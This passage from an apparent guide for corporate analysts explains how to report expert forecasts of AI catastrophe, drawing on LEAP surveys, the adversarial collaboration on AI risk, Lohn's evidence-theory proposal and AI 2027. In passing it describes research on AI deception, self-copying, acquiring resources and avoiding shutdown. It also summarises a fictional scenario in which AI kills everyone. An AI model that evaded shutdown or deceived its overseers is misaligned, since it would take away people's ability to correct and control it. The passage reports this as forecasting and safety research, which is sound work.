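Multiplying the first two medians gives 31%, but the middle member of this panel believes 12%. The real panel is much larger and the gap is probably smaller, but the published medians don't show its size. Elsewhere in Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by calculating each person's ratio before taking the median. The median share of the century's catastrophic risk that experts attributed to AI was about 67% under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. An analyst without the individual answers can't do this calculation, and should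 report the product as "roughly 30%" instead of "31%".

### "Five times the risk"

The institute says the risk of catastrophe is roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. This is accurate for 2050 and 2100. The ratio is largest for 2030, at 12.5, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point, the smallest absolute increase in the table.

A multiple alone is compatible with almost any level of risk. "Five times the risk" could mean an increase from one in a million to five in a million, or from 15% to 75%. The executives March and Shapira describe, who pay more attention to the size of a loss than to its odds, are especially likely to assume the risk is alarmingly high. The phrase "from 1% to 5% by 2050" gives both probabilities and takes no longer to read.

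The phrase also doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth, though readers may take it that way. Alexander (2026) explains why in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, using American elections as an example. Suppose forecasters expect a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The forecast would be the same whether the Democrats would harm the economy or voters would elect them because it was already weak.

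In the same way, an expert who imagines rapid AI progress may also imagine fiercer competition between companies or little government regulation, and some of the extra risk may come from those. Wave 9's forecasters did offer a causal reason, that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but the institute says only that the comparison "partially" identifies the added risk. An executive asked to support a slowdown would also want to see Wave 10, in which the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under rapid progress and 1.65 million under slow progress.

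### The probability of a scenario

Suppose an analyst judges that there is a 25% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and, to keep things simple, a 75% chance of slow progress. A reader who thinks of rapid progress as the dangerous case may come away believing in a 25% chance of disaster. Yet even under rapid progress, the median expert gives a 95% chance that no AI catastrophe happens by 2050. The rapid scenario contributes 0.25 × 5%, or 1.25%, and the slow one 0.75 × 1%, or 0.75%, which makes 2% altogether. (This matches the experts' overall figure, but partly by luck, since LEAP also has a moderate scenario that the example ignores.)

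According to the institute, the average expert in LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so the figures are forecasts of a vote rather than probabilities of the scenarios.

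Bouchard (2025) pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard's analogy was that a forecast giving Joe Biden 55% of the vote doesn't give him a 55% chance of winning. Experts with very different views about the future of AI can also give the same answer. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%. Under the scoring rule the institute used, 23% is also the best answer for an expert who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

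The institute asked this strange question so that it could score the forecasts and reward the accurate ones. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. A co-author of the report defended the approach in reply to Bouchard.

Bouchard had first objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. Panellists had no slower option, which might have anchored their expectations too high. The same author replied that "best matching" also covered slower outcomes, agreed to add those words to the report, and said some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

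Bouchard failed to persuade the institute about the vote, but another forum user, titotal, took up the argument and succeeded. By 2 December the institute had reworded the report and its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

This was one question out of 18, and the institute fixed it within weeks. The corrected sentence is still of little use to an executive, because it is about how a panel will vote and the executive wants to know what AI will do. Anyone who copied the 23% into a slide in November also had no particular reason to check the figure again in December.

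It helps to read the question as the panel saw it, which usually requires the full report. Good Judgment makes a similar complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, saying that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 left out nuance from the full report. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in how people describe them.) LEAP also still uses panel votes. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) depends on when more than half the panel would agree that it has arrived.

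### Percentages or odds

Even a question that asks for a probability can produce very different answers depending on the format in which people have to answer. Bouchard also pointed to a survey the institute published in 2023, which asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000.

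The format and the examples changed at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more, though probably both did. To someone filling in a percentage, 1% or 5% feels small. The lightning example shows how much smaller a chance can be, but it may also lower people's answers by giving them a very small figure to start from. Perhaps most people had no settled belief about the probability and made up an answer when the institute asked.

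Question format may affect experts' answers less. The median LEAP expert was willing to go well below 1%, giving 0.08%, but most of the other catastrophe figures are 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, the round numbers people use when they have no basis for a more precise estimate. The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard regarded the 2023 result as a problem of measuring very low probabilities, separate from ordinary question wording, and said that the institute was testing how much such effects influence LEAP. An analyst who collects estimates from colleagues can run a small test of this kind by asking for each estimate in both formats and following up with anyone whose two answers disagree.

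### The case against using these numbers

Some researchers think governments should ignore such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), two Princeton computer scientists accept that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. But they argue that nobody can justify the numbers in circulation, and that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, no minister would act without asking how they knew.

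An insurer can answer that question by pointing to past accidents. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid impact that ended civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to show how far those judgements diverge.

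At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of that group ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, with a middle half from almost zero to 1%. An AI expert near the top of the first range gave an estimate at least a hundred times that of a superforecaster at the bottom of the second. Few people changed their minds, even though the tournament lasted months and participants could earn money by persuading one another. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

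Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records can't show whom to trust about very rare events. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. G would therefore report 1% for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and on those events G's exaggeration worsens G's Brier score by an average of about 0.00003. Averaged over all events, the difference is about 0.0000003, which chance variation in the scores easily hides.

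They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. Yet G's 1% would justify spending 10,000 times as much on protection as F's one in a million.

The trillion figure depends on the two forecasters predicting different events, and it overstates how hard it is to catch G in general. For example, if G gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, people would have grounds for suspicion, since the chance of that would be only about 5% if the forecasts were right. But this test requires 300 comparable events, and there are none for AI extinction, so the conclusion still holds in that case.

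Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters an incentive to avoid very low estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Readers, too, may not take in what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%.

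### Replies, and what the tournament's results add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* evaluates the tournament's short-term forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The results favour Narayanan and Kapoor on the central point. Participants who did better on the short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks, so short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose extinction estimate to believe.

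Their advice that anyone who must use the estimates should prefer forecasting specialists to AI experts is less well supported. In the tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the domain experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

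Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend forecasting AI milestones instead of extinction. (Narayanan co-wrote the first LEAP report, and most of LEAP's questions have checkable answers.) Milestone forecasts are easier to check, but they have done poorly when checked. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because leading forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

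This weakens the claim that errors are mostly overestimates. In LEAP's figures, rapid progress means more risk, so experts who underestimate the speed of AI will also put the overall risk too low. In the simplified example above, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% would double the risk of catastrophe by 2050, from 2% to 4%. But the risk estimates for the two scenarios, 1% and 5%, are still untested and could be far too high.

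Combining many forecasts improves accuracy up to a point. The tournament's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, although they didn't beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million settled questions, collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Averaging can't remove a bias that forecasters share, because it only cancels errors they make independently.

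A more skilful forecaster doesn't solve the problem either. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast the same kind of catastrophe. Their median was 6% by 2050, three times the experts' 2%, and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One AI model had by then matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary questions. But the models have no more data on past extinctions than people do, so an analyst shouldn't present their 6% as a correction of the experts' figure.

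One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that the uncertainty also applies to their own claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. They favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also make sense if the risk is high. They partly anticipate this in their essay by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. That rule is reasonable for a state, but less obviously right for a company deciding whether to keep a manual backup, because keeping one restricts nobody.

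Another reader pointed out that a forecast can be low because it assumes people will take precautions. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the estimated probability of an impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to build the deflector. The same problem applies to LEAP, because some of Wave 9's forecasters expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before deaths reached 10% of the population. To the extent that their low probabilities assume such precautions, an executive would be wrong to read "2%" as a reason to skip them.

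### Which figures belong in a company's brief

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt companies and other private decision makers from their objection, and think forecasts may help them. A chief executive who spends the firm's own money on backups doesn't have to convince every reasonable citizen. But the forecasts are no more accurate when a company uses them, and the objection applies again if the company quotes the same 2% when lobbying for a law.

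For most company decisions, Wave 9's cybercrime forecasts are more useful than its catastrophe forecasts. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, and many forecasters cite deepfakes and personalised deception. These forecasts start from a recorded total, and anyone can check them each year. They are also relevant to the contract from the first section, because an agent that pays suppliers without staff checks is an attractive target for forged invoices.

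In Wave 9, experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, but a foreign company whose software relied on one of those models would still have lost access. If an executive wants to know whether a supplier's AI might suddenly become unavailable, the analyst has to point out that the panel's 50% covers only restrictions on initial release.

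Sometimes the executive will ask about catastrophe anyway, or the decision will depend on it. The entry in the brief might then read:

> In mid-2026, the median expert on one large panel gave a 2% chance that by 2050 AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The figure was 1% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. We have low confidence in these figures because there are no past cases to check them against. Our recommendation would be the same at 0.1% and at 10%.

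The last sentence is true for the payments contract because the company would want a cap on the agent's payments at any of these probabilities. Where it isn't true, the analyst should replace it with the break-even probability, which has to be calculated from the company's own costs because no panel can supply it.

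## Forecasters 250-fold apart: reporting expert disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI. The typical member of one group thought there was a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the typical member of the other thought the chance was 0.1%. After eight weeks of argument, their estimates were still far apart. An executive who hears only the first figure will be alarmed, and one who hears only the second may stop listening, so the analyst has to report the disagreement.

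*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament and had argued their case well. For the "concerned" group, the institute looked for AI safety researchers and generalists who would probably put the risk above 10%. It began by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, for names.

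The institute therefore built much of the gap into the study when it chose the participants. An analyst who writes "experts disagree by a factor of 250" is partly describing that choice. The study shows that well-informed people hold both views, but not how many hold each.

The event was also narrower than LEAP's catastrophe, which requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. This event required either human extinction or a million-year collapse in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other side's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

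| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Adversarial collaborations often fail to change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had changed, although about 41% said it was complicated.

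The ranges show a problem with the headline ratio. Initially, the highest sceptic's estimate was 30 million times the lowest sceptic's, so by that measure the sceptics disagreed with one another far more than with the other group. Yet the sceptics were all within 3 percentage points of each other, while the group medians were 25 points apart. As with LEAP's "five times the risk", a brief should give the percentages themselves.

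### What explained the gap

The two groups understood each other reasonably well. In a survey at the end, each could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding might take longer than two months, but unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments wasn't the main reason the groups disagreed.

The groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds, and made forecasts on 33 that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer could be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents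 from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

Part of the reason is arithmetical. People with very low estimates must expect them to stay low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

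An unlikely event could still change someone's estimate a great deal. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). An analyst choosing what to watch for should consider how far the estimate could fall, even though the event probably won't happen.

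The groups' long-term expectations explained more of their disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They also gave similar probabilities to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery: 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. They disagreed largely about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

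They also disagreed about whether AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to trust a long theoretical argument without real-world examples.

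When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' median forecasts were 1% and 32%. Rosenberg and colleagues say these forecasts were closer than those for existential catastrophe. That is true of the ratio, now 32 to 1, but the groups were further apart in percentage points.

Many sceptics also thought the risk was worryingly high even at their own low estimates, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". An analyst who presents this group as thinking nothing needs doing will give the executive a false picture of the debate.

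### Why an average misleads

A single middle number for the executive depends heavily on how it is calculated. The mean of the two starting medians is about 12.6%. The median of all 22 starting forecasts is 3.5%, because every sceptic forecast 3% or less and every concerned participant forecast 4% or more. The geometric mean of the two medians, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is 1.6%.

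Suppose these were estimates of the probability of the $2 billion loss in the earlier example, where the break-even probability was 2%. Two of these averages would justify buying the protection, and the third would not. None of the three is close to what the typical member of either group believes.

The first average is defensible if an executive thinks each group is equally likely to have the right figure, because the overall probability is then about 12.6%. But the equal weights come from the institute's decision to invite eleven people from each side, and an analyst who prints the average adopts those weights without saying so.

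A better brief shows the executive how much weight on the concerned group's forecast would change the decision. If w is the chance that the group's 25% is right, and the sceptics' 0.1% is right otherwise, the overall probability is 0.1% + w × 24.9%. That reaches the break-even point of 2% when w is about 0.08. The brief can therefore say that the protection is worth buying for anyone who gives the concerned group more than about an 8% chance of being right. This gives the executive a specific judgement to dispute, which "experts say 12.6%" does not.

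### Belief and Plausibility

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that such a number mixes up how likely the disaster is, how strong the evidence for it is, and whether anyone can rule it out. He would rather ask experts different questions.

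Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. The result of a roll is uncertain to them both because the roll is random and because they don't know what is on the hidden sides.

| Question | How to count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (Belief) | One known star out of six sides | 1/6, or 17% |
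| How likely is a star? (probability) | One star among the three sides seen | 1/3, or 33% |
| How far is a star still possible? (Plausibility) | One known star and three unseen sides, out of six | 4/6, or 67% |

Lohn takes the terms Belief and Plausibility from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them, 3/6 for the die, is ignorance.

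Lohn writes an expert's view on AI as three numbers, [C, N, I], that add up to one. C is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is certainty that there won't, and I is ignorance. In this notation, the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

An expert who says "25%" could mean several things. With [0.25, 0.75, 0], the expert claims to know everything relevant, and Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 0.25. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the probability is also 0.25, but Plausibility is 0.997 because the expert has almost no evidence either way. This second expert would have a strong reason to pay for more research, while the first would have little.

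Lohn then applies this to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.0005/0.5, or 0.001. The concerned could hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.0005/0.002, or 0.25. Both groups would then have a Belief of 0.0005, so they would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is. The 250-fold gap would come from the sceptics having much more evidence against it.

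This only shows what is mathematically possible. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks the two groups' actual arguments suggest different levels of Belief.

### Testing the method

The formula C/(C + N) is one way to turn the three numbers into a probability, but there are others. For the die, the formula gives about 0.33 because it assumes that the hidden sides resemble the seen ones, so that one of the three hidden sides probably has a star. Someone might instead assume that each hidden side is equally likely to be starred or blank, which gives 1/6 + 1/4, or about 0.42. Neither assumption follows from anything the observer has seen.

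The choice makes a modest difference with a die but a large one with Lohn's two groups. Splitting the ignorance evenly raises the sceptics' figure from 0.001 to about 0.25 and the concerned group's from 0.25 to about 0.50, which shrinks the gap from 250-fold to twofold with no change in the evidence.

The formula is also unstable when ignorance is high. In the concerned group's triplet, the 25% rests on a total evidence weight of 0.002. Moving 0.001 from N to ignorance would raise the probability to 50%, and no expert can judge the evidence on human extinction to the nearest thousandth.

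Combining experts involves more choices of this kind. Lohn imagines expert A, who is 15% confident in catastrophe, and expert B, who is 20% confident. Suppose their remaining 85% and 80% are evidence that no catastrophe will happen, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The calculation begins by multiplying each part of A's view by each part of B's:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
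- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

The results change again if the remaining 85% and 80% mean "I don't know", or if the analyst trusts each expert only 30% and treats the rest as ignorance. Lohn also works through these cases and logarithmic pooling, a kind of average for experts who have read the same evidence.

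| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

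Two experts who say 15% and 20% can produce a combined Belief of anything from 3% to 32%. An executive would probably be baffled by a joint figure of 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. Dempster's rule gives this figure when neither expert admits any ignorance, because it then matches Bayes' theorem starting from even odds. Both estimates are below 50%, so each counts as independent evidence against the risk, and together they lower the probability further than either would alone.

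Few people would start from even odds on a catastrophe. If experts A and B both started at 1%, and separate evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of about 81%. Real AI experts read many of the same papers, so their evidence usually overlaps, and a method closer to averaging seems safer.

Lohn admits that the variety of rules is an important shortcoming and that numbers for Belief may be no more accurate than probabilities. Lohn mainly claims that the terms communicate risk better. No study has tested whether executives understand these terms better than a probability with a stated level of confidence.

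Under Lohn's definition, a claim with no evidence for or against it has a Plausibility of 100%. A reader who knows the everyday word "plausible" may instead take "a Plausibility of 99.7%" to mean that disaster is almost certain, though Lohn counts the word's familiarity as an advantage.

Other researchers use "plausible" differently. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies, such as deception and self-copying, that could lead to loss of control. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. An executive could read that a risk is "weakly plausible" in one paper and "99.7% plausible" in another, though both descriptions could fit the same evidence.

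The useful part of Lohn's proposal is that anyone who asks for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. An analyst can report both answers in ordinary words. "We have little evidence that this will happen, and little that it won't" is harder to misread than a triplet, and it keeps an executive from mistaking a lack of evidence for proof of safety.

### Disagreement without a number

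Another approach is to leave out the number, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* does (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its contributors included people with very different views. Among the senior advisers were Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people warning about AI, and Narayanan, who thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

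Bengio and colleagues often list the possibilities when the future is in dispute. They call it "plausible" that AI progress to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, and they give a possible cause of a slowdown and of an acceleration. People who disagree about the future can all accept this list. It also makes the breadth of the range obvious, which the phrase "serious possibility" did not do for Kent's colleagues. But an executive planning a five-year investment learns only that all three futures deserve some thought, not how much weight to give each.

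An analyst should also be careful about writing "the international report concludes". Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the report gathers evidence and identifies existing agreement but doesn't try to create new agreement. The 2026 edition states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor. The IPCC goes further, according to Bommasani. Its authors meet repeatedly to debate their differences, and where they can't agree, they may describe the alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. If one of a company's analysts disagrees with the recommendation, the team could describe the disagreement in two sentences.

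Bengio and colleagues are more helpful on what to do about the uncertainty. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI develops quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

For a company, this suggests stating the consequences of both mistakes. With the payments contract, an unnecessary spending cap takes some staff time, and the company can remove it in an afternoon. If a cap is needed but missing, the company could lose whatever the agent pays out before someone notices. When one mistake does little harm and is reversible, the executive can often decide without knowing which experts are right.

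AI developers have already made decisions this way. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In Lohn's terms, the companies acted on Plausibility rather than Belief, which made sense because the possible harm was so great.

### Facts, causes and values

More evidence helps only with some disagreements. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT and University of Queensland study whose one-in-five figure Axios reported. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts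 judged 24 risks, but each estimated severity only for risks in their own area of expertise.

For each of 24 AI risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming nobody took extra precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" precautions. Without the precautions, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. With them, it stayed above 10% for five.

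These averages hide a familiar disagreement. Most experts expected "substantial" harm, but Saeri and colleagues found that they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. For "dangerous capabilities", the average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the researchers had measured the average. Individual answers could lie far outside it, but an executive could easily take it to mean that nearly all the experts answered between 17% and 26%.

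Combining the risk estimates into one overall probability would be a mistake, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, for example, treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, includes the researchers' warning against combining the figures.

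Saeri and colleagues draw a distinction that is more useful in a brief. They regard disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk as largely factual, since better evidence could settle it, and disagreement about who is responsible as largely a matter of values. For example, whether a cloud computing company should answer for harm that its customers' AI agents cause depends on views about blame and liability, so more data won't settle it. This distinction is the researchers' interpretation of the answers, not a measured result, but it makes sense.

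The payments contract raises both kinds of question. Staff can test the agent to find out how often forged invoices get past it. The vendor and the customer have to negotiate who should bear the loss. If an analyst lists both questions under "uncertainties", the executive may ask for more research on liability when the company needs a lawyer.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several AI models to trace the sources of disagreement about AI among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. The models sorted each argument into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Current facts made up 39% of what the speakers said but only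 19% of the disagreements.

One of their examples compares Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that a defence developed after the first failure is useless if nobody survives that failure. A brief that described LeCun as careless about human life, or Yampolskiy as hostile to technology, would misrepresent their disagreement.

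Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and people may leave out their real reasons in an interview. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but they didn't check how the models classified the disagreements. The results still fit those of the adversarial collaboration, whose participants also argued mostly about what AI would do and how society would respond.

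Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that people will revise their forecasts as evidence accumulates, and that research can narrow disagreements about causes. The adversarial collaboration gives less reason for optimism, since even the answers to its best short-term questions would do little to close the gap. An executive who postpones a decision until the experts agree may wait decades.

### Writing the disagreement down

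A brief can still tell the executive what to watch for, but the observation has to be specific, because people will interpret a vague one to suit their existing views. For example, "AI avoids being shut down" could mean that a program rents servers from several cloud companies so that copies survive if one is switched off. It could also mean that a program breaks into a secured data centre, which is much harder.

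The analyst should also check whether the event has already happened. On self-copying, Uuk and colleagues found two studies with conflicting results and called the evidence "speculative". Their review covered systems available up to mid-2025, so an analyst writing in late 2026 would need to look for newer tests before using self-copying as a trigger for reopening the decision.

Suppose a company has to decide whether to support a bill requiring independent tests of the most capable AI systems. The paragraph on expert disagreement might read:

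> Experts disagree widely about whether AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. In a 2023 study that recruited people from both sides, the median estimate after two months of debate was 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other. We have not averaged them. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon, whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, and whether society would respond in time. The sceptical group would become more worried if independent tests showed that AI could copy itself to new computers, pay for them, and keep running when its operators tried to stop it. The concerned group would become less worried if tests up to 2030 found no such abilities. The groups would probably still disagree after either result. We recommend supporting the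 bill because the tests would produce evidence that both groups consider relevant. We would reconsider if the cost of testing exceeded our budget limit.

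## AI 2027 and its revised dates: reporting timelines

The two groups in the 2023 debate disagreed largely about dates, and an executive who accepts that AI may one day do most office work will want a date too. Researchers use the word "timeline" for a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. AI 2027 is the best-known example.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company with the world's largest data centres. In 2025, AI assistants impress people in demonstrations but bungle real tasks. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from writing all of its code to far exceeding human intelligence. In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. The authors then wrote a second, more hopeful ending, in which development slows down.

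The lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. It said it was trying to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

### The most likely year and the middle year

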